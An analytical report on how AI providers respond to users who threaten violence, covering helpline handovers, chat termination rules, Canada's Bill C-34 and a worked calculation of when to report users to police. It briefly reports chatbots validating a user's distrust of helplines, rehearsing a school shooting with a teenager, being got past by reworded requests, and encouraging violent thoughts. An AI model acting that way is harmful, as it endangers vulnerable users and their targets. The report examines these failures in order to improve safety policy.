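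No study has tested whether such a warning would stop a user from talking to an assistant. Some therapists' patients and helpline callers hold back when they fear a report, so some users surely would too. The warning would probably affect people differently. A man who was only venting has a reason to answer, because he can correct a misunderstanding before police come to his home. The San Francisco man and the Korean man might both have taken that chance. Someone who is planning an attack has good reason to stop talking, or to switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where no provider can read what he writes.

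The warning would therefore do the most harm in the cases that matter most. Zhou wrote to ChatGPT for two months, and his former girlfriend is safer because nothing made him stop writing. That is a serious argument for saying nothing, but it doesn't justify silence in every case. Zhou had volunteered his plans, and a provider doesn't have to interrupt a user with a warning each time he writes something alarming. The duty to warn is stronger when the assistant itself draws out the details, because it is then asking the user to trust it, and he can't sensibly decide whether to do so without knowing who else will see his answer.

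In the other cases, a plain statement when a user opens an account, repeated somewhere visible in the chat window, would be enough notice. Many users would forget it, so it would silence fewer of them than a warning in the middle of a conversation. If a user has already revealed a target, a weapon and a day, the provider can call the police without further notice or more questions from the assistant.

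The provider should also tell a user that it reported him, once the police no longer think telling him would endanger anyone. The Korean man found out when officers came to search his flat. A user the police never visited might never find out, and then could not correct errors in the report.

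## Handing the user to a helper or ending the chat

If the assistant asks Derek's colleague whether he means it about Monday, and he answers "Yes" or refuses to say, it can offer to pass him to a person trained to help. It can also close the conversation. Providers worked on both options in 2026. A handover gives the user somebody else to talk to, but closing the chat may end the only conversation he was having about Derek.

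### Helplines for distress, but few for anger

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired the startup ThroughLine to connect users with helplines. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes a constantly checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When an AI company's system detects a possible crisis, such as self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which finds a nearby service with people answering.

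In ChatGPT, the user may see a small message such as "Help is available", with local helplines he can contact in one click. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the company doesn't pass the chat to the helpline, and the counsellor can't see the user's account. This protects his privacy and may make someone who fears being reported more willing to call. But the counsellor won't know what he told ChatGPT unless he repeats it. OpenAI doesn't monitor what he says to the helpline, so ChatGPT can't tell whether the call calmed him. An assistant could make it easier to explain the situation again by drafting two or three sentences for the counsellor, which the user could change, send or delete.

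It is less clear who Derek's colleague should ring. An older list of 23 crisis topics from ThroughLine includes bullying, stress, relationships, and "School & work", but nothing for people who are furious or afraid of what they might do to somebody. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* now advertises 24 topics, with suicide, eating disorders, sexual assault and scams as examples. A counsellor on a work-stress line may be good at listening to a man who got an unfair warning but have no training in what to do when he mentions the car park.

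Some helplines take callers who are violent themselves. In Britain, the charity Respect runs a confidential phone line for people who abuse their partners. It would suit the man parked outside Leah's house much better than a suicide line, but it isn't meant for quarrels between colleagues.

### A planned service for extremists

ThroughLine wants to extend its work to users who show signs of violent extremism. Taylor told Free Malaysia Today that a tool for these users would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. ThroughLine would build the chatbot with advice from the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after a terrorist killed 51 worshippers at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Taylor said ThroughLine was working with "the correct experts" instead of relying on the general text that large language models learn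 from.

In April 2026, ThroughLine was testing the technology and had set no release date. In August, the company's home page did not list it as a product. An adviser to the Christchurch Call hoped to offer it to gaming forum moderators and worried parents, so people may first encounter it somewhere other than an AI assistant.

ThroughLine had not decided whether the tool would alert the authorities about dangerous users. Taylor said the decision would take into account the risk of provoking those users. Leaving this undecided is awkward because a user who accepts a handover expects a helper, and if that helper can call the police, he ought to know before he starts talking. Helplines have the same problem, but callers can at least look up a helpline's policy. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the idea "good and necessary" and said its success might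 depend on the follow-up and the services users reach.

The Christchurch Call Foundation has used a benchmark called Elevate to test how 11 ordinary chatbots handle grievances. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed the foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice about the benchmark. In some scenarios the user looks for information, and the chatbot should notice the risk and hold back. In others the user vents a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid escalating it ideologically. Human judges decided by majority because they often disagreed about where harm begins. The same disagreement would arise every day with a handover tool, and a man who was only complaining about immigration or his ex-wife may be insulted by an offer of deradicalisation.

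Derek's colleague has no ideology that anyone knows of, so a tool for extremists would probably not pick him up.

### What happened on Pornhub

The closest thing to a tested handover involved people searching a pornography site for sexual images of children. They are very different from furious users, but they too have reason to fear the police, haven't asked for help, and may harm somebody else.

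Since February 2021, Pornhub has shown a warning to UK users who enter certain search terms. A chatbot called reThink began appearing alongside the warning in March 2022. Both told users that child sexual abuse material is illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's free, anonymous service for people worried about their own sexual interest in children. The Internet Watch Foundation, which operated the chatbot, says that more than 28,000 banned terms trigger it. The chatbot used fixed replies, and about four in five of its users clicked buttons instead of typing.

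Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted what followed up to August 2023.

| Step | Number | Share of chatbot displays |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot appeared on screen | About 2.8 million | |
| User asked for information about Stop It Now | 1,656 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| User clicked through to its website | 490 | About 1 in 5,700 |
| Contact with its helpline | About 68, from 46 people | About 1 in 41,000 |

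The shares somewhat understate how well the chatbot worked, because the same person could trigger it repeatedly and some of the search terms were ambiguous. Staff also identified the 68 contacts only because the callers mentioned a chatbot or a warning, which an anonymous caller might not do. But some of those callers said they had seen it on other sites, so they may not belong in the count. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, only about one display in 400 would have led to a contact.

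The effect on searches looks better. In July 2021, with only the warning in place, 0.101% of searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot running, the figure was 0.080%, about a fifth lower. The partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023, and the share that month was 0.088%. Scanlan and colleagues treat this rise as evidence that the chatbot deterred people beyond what the warning did.

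That is possible, but the comparison is weak. The partners had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before they switched the chatbot off, so July 2023 differed from July 2022 in two ways. Nobody randomly assigned users to see the chatbot or not, and the evaluation had no comparison group that saw neither message and no figures from before the first warnings. Searches fell over the whole period, perhaps for reasons unrelated to either message. Scanlan and colleagues accept that other factors may have contributed and say the project was responsible "at least in part". The Internet Watch Foundation drops that qualification in its summary and says that the warning and the chatbot reduced searches.

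About 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues call these users the "desist" group. But a session covers one browser on one device, so a user who opened a private window would have been counted as new. Users might also have concluded that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and looked elsewhere, which the evaluation couldn't track.

Deterrence is also less useful in Derek's case than it is for searches for abuse material. Those searches are part of the harm, so reducing them is good in itself, provided people don't search elsewhere. But a threat typed to an assistant is only a sign of harm to come. If a warning makes Derek's colleague stop writing about Monday, Derek may be in just as much danger even though the chat looks better.

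#### Why so few people rang

Some obstacles were practical. Use of the chatbot peaked at about 10 p.m., after the helpline had closed. The helpline was open until 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday and until 5 p.m. on Friday, and was closed at weekends. Derek's colleague, who wrote on a Friday evening, would have had to wait until Monday morning to reach a service with those hours.

The chatbot was also bad at conversation. Scanlan and colleagues had records of only 132 exchanges, and about half of the typed ones they examined went wrong. Users swore at it, protested that they had done nothing illegal, or asked real questions that it couldn't answer. One wrote "why i like young girls?", which gave the chatbot a very clear opening to offer help. Current assistants would handle that far better. Scanlan and colleagues recommended a chatbot that was "empathetic without being therapeutic" and could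 transfer the conversation straight to a person.

Better conversation wouldn't remove the fear a warning can cause. Some callers rang in a panic because they thought they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others wanted the helpline to remove the warning from their screen and grew angry when staff couldn't. Requests for information fell over the course of the project, most sharply after the first three months, perhaps because the same people had seen the message too often. If an assistant shows a helpline number after every angry sentence, users will probably stop reading it.

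A user who has just told an assistant about Derek may still be easier to hand over to a helper than someone typing a search term, because he has already confided in something that replies. Nobody has shown this, but a provider could test it without much intrusion by asking users a day later whether they had contacted anyone.

### Separating help from reports

A provider can do all of this without deciding whether to call the police. *Between 988 and 911*, a 2026 report from the NYU Center on Tech Policy, proposes a law based on separating these steps from that decision.

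The framework would reserve referrals to the authorities for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and a person would have to review each referral. Providers could decide how to respond to chats that are worrying but not clearly illegal. The 988 line could support users whose threats are connected to a personal crisis. Providers would have to write, publish and follow a "violence escalation policy". The law would protect users' privacy and would not require providers to monitor every chat, but it would hold them accountable for carrying out their policies in good faith.

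Most of the responses would not involve the state, which is the main advantage for a furious user. Derek's colleague named a person and a day, but a reviewer could doubt that he was serious and would have some time before Monday. The provider could try handing him to a helper first, and refer him only if his answer made the threat more credible. With a published policy, he could also find out what might get him reported, which few providers' policies now make possible.

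But the three conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI's leaders decided against reporting the Tumbler Ridge user because they saw no credible and imminent planning, and they could presumably have made the same decision under this framework. The framework would have required them to have a public policy for such users that included something besides a ban. Whether that would have helped depends on the policy, since a company judged on its good faith could write a weak one and follow it.

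Referring users to 988 also needs work before anyone relies on it, because the line gives its counsellors little guidance on callers who threaten others. A California bill, the Protective AI Use Safety and Escalation (PAUSE) Act, has the same weakness. According to the California State Assembly, it would require companion chatbots to warn users who express an intent to harm themselves or others, encourage them to seek human support, and refer them to 988. Lawmakers seem to be choosing 988 because it is well known. If they want it to take angry callers, they should fund training for its counsellors.

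### Two rules for ending a chat

OpenAI's plan of 30 October 2026 allows ChatGPT to end chats that fixate on violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company describes this as a way to intervene earlier and is developing it with experts in mental health and violence prevention. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. Constantin reports that it will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks for any user or compare in detail how much harm they did.

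OpenAI said in October that these safeguards would start to appear within weeks. It has not defined the warning signs or published how many chats ChatGPT has ended. Its promised safety report will cover the second half of 2026, so it could include that number. The most useful figure would be how many users returned to the same subject after ChatGPT ended the chat.

Fixation is hard to recognise from text. A woman afraid of her former partner might write to ChatGPT every night about what he could do to her, mentioning the petrol, the car outside and the children in every message. Her chats would be full of violence towards a particular person, but ending them would be a terrible mistake. A classifier could also mistake a novelist, or a juror after a murder trial, for a fixated user.

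Anthropic's August 2025 rule, made mainly for Claude's own sake, lets Claude end a conversation only as a last resort or when the user asks it to. The user can then edit an earlier message and continue from there. Claude must not end the conversation if the user might be about to harm themselves or somebody else.

The exception matters most for the users Claude would otherwise have most reason to leave. In Anthropic's tests, the requests Claude was most averse to included attempts to get information for large-scale violence or terrorism. Someone who keeps asking how to attack a crowd after repeated refusals is an extreme case of persistent harmful requests, but he may also be about to hurt people. Anthropic resolves this conflict by keeping the chat open. That achieves very little if Claude only repeats its refusal, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what Claude should do while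 the chat stays open.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Section 51 would require a response between handing the user over and ending the chat. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm himself or do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct him to a crisis service. The service would have to suit his situation, be available at that moment and let him talk to a person.

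| | OpenAI's plan, October 2026 | Anthropic's rule, August 2025 | Bill C-34, section 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | Persistent abuse or harmful requests | A stated intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure |
| What the assistant does | Can end the chat | May end the chat as a last resort | Interrupts at once and directs the user to a human crisis service |
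| Afterwards | Possible pause of the account after several ended chats | User can start a new chat at once | Not specified |
| User who may be about to hurt someone | No exception announced | Claude must keep the chat open | Same duty to interrupt |

Derek's colleague would probably trigger section 51 with his first message, since smashing a man's face in could seriously injure him. ChatGPT would then have to interrupt the conversation before asking whether he meant it. The bill doesn't forbid the conversation from continuing afterwards, so a provider could try to do both in one reply: "You can talk to someone now on this number. Do you mean it about Monday?" A regulator might accept that as an interruption or might require a complete stop, and regulations under section 52 could settle which is needed.

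The requirement that the service be open, suitable and human is the best part of the section. It would rule out sending someone to a helpline that has closed for the day. But it may be impossible to meet when a man threatens a colleague on a Friday night, unless Canada sets up or funds a service that will take him.

Taken literally, the trigger is very broad and would cover "I'm going to kill my brother, he's eaten my lunch", because it states an intention to kill. A provider would have a strong motive to interrupt whenever in doubt, because it could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and fines of up to $20 million or 5%, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The experience on Pornhub suggests that people stop responding to messages that interrupt them if they see them too often.

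Bill C-34 would not require providers to report anyone, but section 58 would require them to give the new regulator their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version would have to leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could prejudice an investigation, so Canadians would usually learn how many reports a company made, but not how many concerned a joke. That is still more than most providers now publish. Section 58 doesn't expressly require providers to disclose how many interrupted users reached a helper, which would show whether section 51 worked.

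Other sections would require providers to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages serious violence or poses as a human being or a licensed professional. A Canadian service that copied the invented "Emily Carter" who calmed people in Li and Shih's experiment would break the rule on posing as a human being.

The bill is far from taking effect. The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) page showed no second-reading debate by late July, and the bill was still at second reading in late August. Officials expected it to take about a year to pass and another 18 months to set up the regulator, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*. On that timetable, enforcement of section 51 would not begin until around the end of 2028.

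### The case for cutting him off

Some critics want the law to go further. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told Global News that chatbots should recognise distress or suicidal thoughts, point the user to help, and then end the conversation. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in 2025, is suing OpenAI to get "hard stops" in conversations about self-harm.

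Carrier's lawsuit contains the strongest argument for ending chats. It alleges that ChatGPT at first told Alice to seek help, but later agreed with her dislike of helplines and said they could "feel downright dangerous". No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, ChatGPT undid its own handover by continuing to talk. An assistant that offers Derek's colleague a helpline and agrees an hour later that counsellors are useless would have done better to end the chat after offering the helpline.

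Ending a chat is also the most dependable way to stop an assistant from reinforcing a fixation. The Texas teenager spent hours rehearsing a school shooting with ChatGPT, and the Tumbler Ridge user got past refusals by changing her wording. Rewording can't get a user past a closed chat, though the user can open another. If someone has been using the assistant to imagine an attack in more and more detail, the contact he loses is harmful.

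But this argument is against continuing a bad conversation, and a provider can often stop that without closing the chat by having the assistant drop the role-play. Closing the chat is safer if tests show that the assistant drifts back into agreeing with the user over a long exchange. If it reliably stays out of the fantasy and keeps asking about the real world, closing the chat mostly loses information.

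Taylor objects that people tell an AI things they would be too embarrassed to tell anyone else. If it ends the chat at that point, he says, nobody finds out and the user may still have no help. The claim that nobody finds out isn't quite right for ChatGPT, since OpenAI has to count ended chats in order to pause accounts, but a count doesn't mean that a person knows what happened. Unless a closed chat goes to a reviewer, the company could cut off Derek's colleague on Friday evening and not look into it before Monday.

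### Where he goes next

A user cut off by one assistant can open another in seconds, and the next one may be far less careful. In the 2025 tests that ASIS reported, some chatbots hardly ever refused to help a would-be attacker. Those models are now out of date, but a determined user needs to find only one service with weak safeguards, or a model he can run on his own computer.

Most of the evidence that people move to other services comes from outside AI chat. Free Malaysia Today cites a 2025 study from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that sympathisers of militant groups moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms tightened moderation under pressure from the police. But those sympathisers were looking for each other and could move as a group. A lonely man who is used to ChatGPT may not bother to switch, or may ring a friend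 instead.

Two cases already described suggest otherwise. The Tumbler Ridge user returned to ChatGPT after her ban, so OpenAI still had her chats. On Pornhub, people whose first recorded act was a banned search usually stayed on the site after the warning and watched legal videos, although some may also have searched elsewhere. Many users of an assistant have a similar reason to stay, because they also need it for work or homework. Closing a chat doesn't take away that reason, as a ban or a long pause would.

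The law can also push people away. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told CNA that Bill C-34 would move children to "riskier, smaller platforms", many of which Canada could not block. The bill lets the government regulate a small chatbot service that poses a significant risk. But the Canadian law firm Osler explains that the bill's definition covers only systems that communicate over the internet, so a model that runs entirely on the user's own machine would seem to fall outside it.

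Displacement is therefore a good reason to use bans sparingly, but a weaker reason not to close a single chat. It would be wrong to let an assistant keep rehearsing an attack with a user merely because a worse assistant might do the same. A user who wants help with an attack also has much more reason to look for an unsupervised model than one who was venting. If he leaves, the provider can no longer see his messages, just when they might have justified a call to the police.

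A provider shouldn't close a chat about hurting a real person until a reviewer has seen it, unless the assistant is making matters worse and can't be corrected. The last message should direct the user to a service that is open at that hour and tell him he can come back to talk about the written warning.

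## When asking first is worth the delay: a worked calculation

If a provider keeps a chat open, the assistant can ask the user what he means, but the person he is angry with may be in danger until he answers. A simple calculation can show when the answer is worth waiting for. Its numbers are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured them for users of AI assistants.

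### When to report

Let p be the chance that the user will attack someone if the provider does nothing. L is the harm an attack does, and R is the share of attacks that a report prevents. C is the harm of reporting someone who would never have attacked anyone, such as a frightening police visit or an arrest.

On average, a report prevents harm worth p × R × L and causes harm worth (1 − p) × C. The provider should report when the first amount is larger, which rearranges to:

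p / (1 − p) > C / (R × L)

The left-hand side is the odds of an attack, or the number of attackers for each harmless user in the same position. Suppose L is 1,000 and C is 5, so an attack is 200 times as bad as a needless report. Suppose also that R is 0.5, so reporting an attacker stops the attack half the time. The threshold is then 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or odds of 0.01. At those odds, the provider would report 100 harmless people for every attacker.

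The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the police usually believed the user and let him go, as they did with Poddar, a report might stop only one attack in ten, and the threshold would rise to 0.05. An L of 1,000 is also more appropriate for a killing than for a punch. If L is 50 for the beating that Derek's colleague has in mind, the threshold is 0.2, or a chance of about one in six. The provider could then reasonably report Leah's former partner but not Derek's colleague, even if it thought both equally likely to act.

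### What an answer can change

Now suppose the assistant asks the user whether he means it. An alarming answer multiplies the odds that he is an attacker by 20, and a reassuring one divides them by 5. Those figures would be right if about 81% of attackers and about 4% of harmless users gave alarming answers.

| User | Odds before asking | After an alarming answer | After a reassuring answer | Best decision at a threshold of 0.01 |
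|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague outburst, such as "I could kill my boss" | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | Report only if the answer is alarming |
| Leah's former partner, once he has said he parks outside her house | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.004 | Report unless the answer is reassuring |
| The same man, once he has mentioned petrol and Friday | 0.11 | 2.2 | 0.022 | Report whatever he answers |

When a threat includes a named target, a weapon and a date, the odds stay at more than twice the threshold even after a reassuring answer, so asking can't change the decision and isn't worth the delay. At these values, a question can change the decision only if the odds start between 0.0005 and 0.05.

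Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Testing is worthwhile between them, and above the higher one the doctor should treat without testing.

In the vague outburst case, with 100 attackers and 100,000 harmless users, the rule would lead the provider to report about 81 of the attackers and 4,000 of the harmless users. This would prevent about 40 attacks. Anyone who thinks preventing that many attacks doesn't justify 4,000 needless police visits must believe that C is higher than 5.

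A user may also not answer. Silence should trigger a report on a vague outburst only if attackers are at least ten times as likely as other users to fall silent, which seems unlikely because people close chat windows for many reasons. For the man parked outside Leah's house, the odds were already above the threshold before the assistant asked, so his silence is no reason to withhold the report.

### The time an answer takes

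For a vague outburst, waiting costs nothing compared with not asking, because the provider wasn't going to report the user anyway. The delay matters when the odds already justify a report. Asking first spares the 96% of harmless users who give reassuring answers, but it misses the 19% of attackers who give them too, as well as anyone who attacks before the provider acts. If d is the share of attacks that happen during the delay, asking first beats reporting at once only while the odds are below:

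0.01 × 0.96 / (1 − 0.81 × (1 − d))

| Share of attacks that happen during the delay | Highest odds at which asking first is better |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.035 |
| 25% | 0.024 |
| 50% | 0.016 |

At odds of 0.02, the provider should stop waiting for Leah's former partner to reply if more than about a third of such attacks would happen before he did. That large a share would hardly ever happen during ten minutes of questions, but it might during an overnight wait, or during ten minutes with someone who writes that he will attack "right now".

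Research on killings by partners suggests there is usually some time between the first warning and the killing. Rumpf, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, reviewed 47 publications and found that killers had announced their intentions between one day and two years beforehand. Signs of planning appeared between a few hours and a year before the killing. But some attackers give no useful warning. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the gunman posted his only clear statement of intent about a minute before he attacked, too late for a question or a report.

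Imminence therefore matters more to whether there is time to ask first than to whether to report. An attack planned for next spring would do as much harm as one planned for tomorrow, although the planner has longer to change his mind. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examined the public policies of six American AI companies and found that only OpenAI limited its reports to imminent risks. The researchers would normally require imminence too, but would make an exception, published in advance, when a chat reveals concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a human reviewer finds that the user intends to attack and realistically could. The calculation supports that exception, because preparations raise the odds of an attack even if the user hasn't chosen a day.

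### Talking as prevention, and asking during review

The calculation so far includes only the benefit of the information gained by asking, but the conversation may also stop some attacks. Suppose it stops one in ten. In the vague-outburst group, that would prevent ten attacks before the provider reported anybody, including some by users whose answers had sounded harmless.

A short delay could be worth it even for the man with the petrol. The provider will report him whatever he says, but talking to him first might make him give up the plan. The delay would be worth it if fewer than about one in nine of the attacks that talking didn't stop happened during the delay. If talking stops no attacks, no delay is worth it in his case.

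Nobody knows the figure, and it could be negative. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 82 messages in which users discussed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%. Those logs record delusional spirals, so they are a poor guide to the average angry user. But an assistant that replied like that could easily cause more attacks than it prevented.

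The assistant can avoid most of the conflict between asking and reporting promptly by asking while staff review the chat. The reviewers need some time to read the conversation anyway, so if the user answers before they finish, the delay d is zero. The provider would have to leave the account open during the review and show the reviewers each new message. In the case of the man with the petrol, the provider can call the police at once while the assistant keeps talking to him in case that helps.

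### What happened after real threats

The odds are the hardest input to estimate. The best long follow-up of people who threatened to kill is *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007). It used police records to trace, ten years later, 613 of the 668 adults convicted of that offence in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 and 1994. By then, 44.4% had been convicted of a further violent offence, and 19 people (3%) had committed a homicide.

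Most of that violence was against people other than the original victim. Eighty-five offenders targeted the original victim again, sometimes with another threat or by stalking. Original victims suffered 50 assaults, three rapes, three attempted murders and five killings. Over ten years, these attacks come to about 10% of the group, or odds of 0.11, the same as for the man with the petrol. Spread evenly over that time, the risk would be less than one in 1,000 a month, close to the odds for the vague outburst. A provider should use the odds for the period in which its report could protect someone, rather than the ten-year rate.

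These offenders also differ from people who type threats to an assistant. The offence required a frightened victim, and 87% of the offenders whose method was recorded had made the threat verbally. Victims report only about 30% of frightening threats to the police. For three-fifths of the group, the threat was a minor part of more serious offending. Two-fifths had previously used public mental health services, and almost two-thirds had a record of drug or alcohol problems. A user who tells an assistant he will kill his boss has not yet frightened anyone and may have none of these problems. His odds of violence are probably much lower, although Warren and colleagues counted only violence that led to a conviction.

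Their study gives some idea of how much a reviewer could learn from a user's background. A statistical model using mental disorder, drug or alcohol misuse, age at first conviction and the absence of earlier convictions rated 67% of those who became violent as high risk and 71% of those who didn't as low risk. In the calculation, a high-risk result multiplies the odds by about 2.3, and a low-risk result divides them by about 2.2. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same people they had used to build it. A multiplier of 20 from one question looks optimistic by comparison, though a question about Friday is directly about the plan.

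American schools come closer to asking first, because a team usually assesses a pupil who makes a threat before anyone decides what to do. Kerere, Maeng and Huang (2026), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, studied 14,126 such cases in Florida and found that an attack followed in 10.9% of them. The teams had classed some threats as transient (not serious) and others as substantive (somebody needed protection). An attack followed about a third of the substantive threats and fewer than a tenth of the transient ones.

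A substantive rating therefore raised the odds about fourfold, and a transient rating lowered them by less than half. The true difference may be larger, because the teams took protective action on the threats they thought serious and presumably prevented some attacks. *BTAM*, a review of school threat assessment (Daviess, 2026), cites a smaller study in which pupils were 36 times as likely to try to carry out a substantive threat as a transient one. Teams still make mistakes. In 2013 a Colorado pupil killed another student and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk.

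Only 38 of the Florida cases involved a serious injury, so the odds of one were about 0.003. The 10.9% rate doesn't justify calling the police about every pupil, because most of the attacks were much less harmful than an L of 1,000 implies. The schools seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since law enforcement action followed only 1% and 1.8% of assessments in two large studies that Daviess reviews.

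The rate can be far higher among psychiatric patients. *No Idle Threat* (2019) found that 55% of threats by 236 Australian patients led to violence. The researchers drew the sample from incident reports, and staff may be more likely to write up a threat when violence follows. The rate evidently depends on who makes the threat and how researchers learn of it.

Evidence on R is even thinner. In one study of schools in five states, people averted about a quarter of the attacks that pupils attempted, but that figure excludes pupils who gave up the idea before trying anything. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found that the people behind averted shootings had revealed their plans more often than those behind completed ones. This fits the idea that reports prevent attacks, but a plot that nobody hears about is unlikely to become an averted case.

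### Which warning signs should raise the odds?

The odds of 0.11 for the man with the petrol are based on the assumption that a weapon and a date make an attack much more likely. The evidence that a date matters is weak. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* found that neither a deadline nor the plausibility of a threat was associated with approaching the target. Among people with a grievance, those who had kept up the behaviour longer and used more means of communication were more likely to approach. Approaching someone is different from attacking them, and partners differ from public figures, but a reviewer should probably still give more weight to the man's two nights outside Leah's house than to his choice of Friday.

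Studies of partner killings, like the Secret Service study, start from people who attacked, so they don't measure what a provider needs to know, which is how often people who announce an intention to kill go on to do so. Rumpf and colleagues found homicide announcements in 16% to 97% of cases, depending on the study. A history of violence preceded 67% to 75% of killings by partners, yet far fewer than 1% of cases of partner violence end in a death.

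### Where the calculation fails

The value of an answer depends on how often attackers lie. If only half of them gave alarming answers, a reassuring one would divide the odds by about 2 instead of 5. The man parked outside Leah's house would then stay just above the threshold however harmless he sounded, so the provider should report him anyway. An alarming answer would still multiply the odds by about 12. As more attackers lie, reassuring answers therefore become nearly useless well before alarming ones do.

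The harms are also hard to compare on one scale. Mossman (1995), in *Dangerous Decisions*, made a similar calculation for psychiatrists deciding whether to commit a patient to hospital. The psychologist John Monahan had suggested that ten needless three-day commitments might be better than one killing, and Mossman suspected that most readers would accept more than ten. Yet when he and a colleague surveyed college students, 28% said they would rather have a man attack them with a knife than spend three days in hospital against their will. For those students, C is larger than L. C should also include the effect on other users who say less after hearing about a report. Nobody has measured this effect for AI assistants, and Cheon and colleagues can cite only analogies, such as the fall in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed US government surveillance.

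Mossman's conclusion that such uncertainties make most criticism of these decisions untenable goes too far for the clearest cases. If the odds of 0.11 are roughly right, the provider should still report the man with the petrol even if C rises from 5 to 50. Much smaller changes in the estimates could reverse the decisions nearer the threshold.

The value of asking first depends on the attack rate among angry chatbot users, which is unknown. If the odds for a vague outburst are 0.0001, an alarming answer raises them only to 0.002, and the provider shouldn't report either way. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter don't establish the rate, because if those users all had odds of 0.01, only about two would have attacked anyone.

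Judging a person by odds at all is also open to a moral objection. Mossman (2006), in *Critique of Pure Risk Assessment or, Kant Meets Tarasoff*, argues that therapists should respond to a patient's explicit, credible threat and stop treating patients as statistical sources of risk. If a provider adopted that rule, it would protect users who merely resemble violent people. But someone would still have to decide whether "I'm going to kill her" was credible, and that judgment involves much of the same uncertainty.

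Finally, the calculation adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. *Referral rates for school threat assessment* found that 41% of 15,301 assessments in one state's schools concerned students with disabilities, a disproportionate share. An assistant's questions could also affect some groups disproportionately, because a user who takes them literally, or writes in a second language, may sound alarming without meaning any harm. If 8% of harmless users in such a group gave alarming answers instead of 4%, the provider would report twice as many of them needlessly. An alarming answer after a vague outburst would then raise the odds only to the threshold.

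C also varies from person to person. For someone whom police are likely to hurt, or who lives where a private threat can be a felony, C might be 50 instead of 5, which would raise the threshold to 0.1. A provider that uses one average value for everyone will report these people too readily. But if it raises the threshold for them, the people they threaten get less protection.
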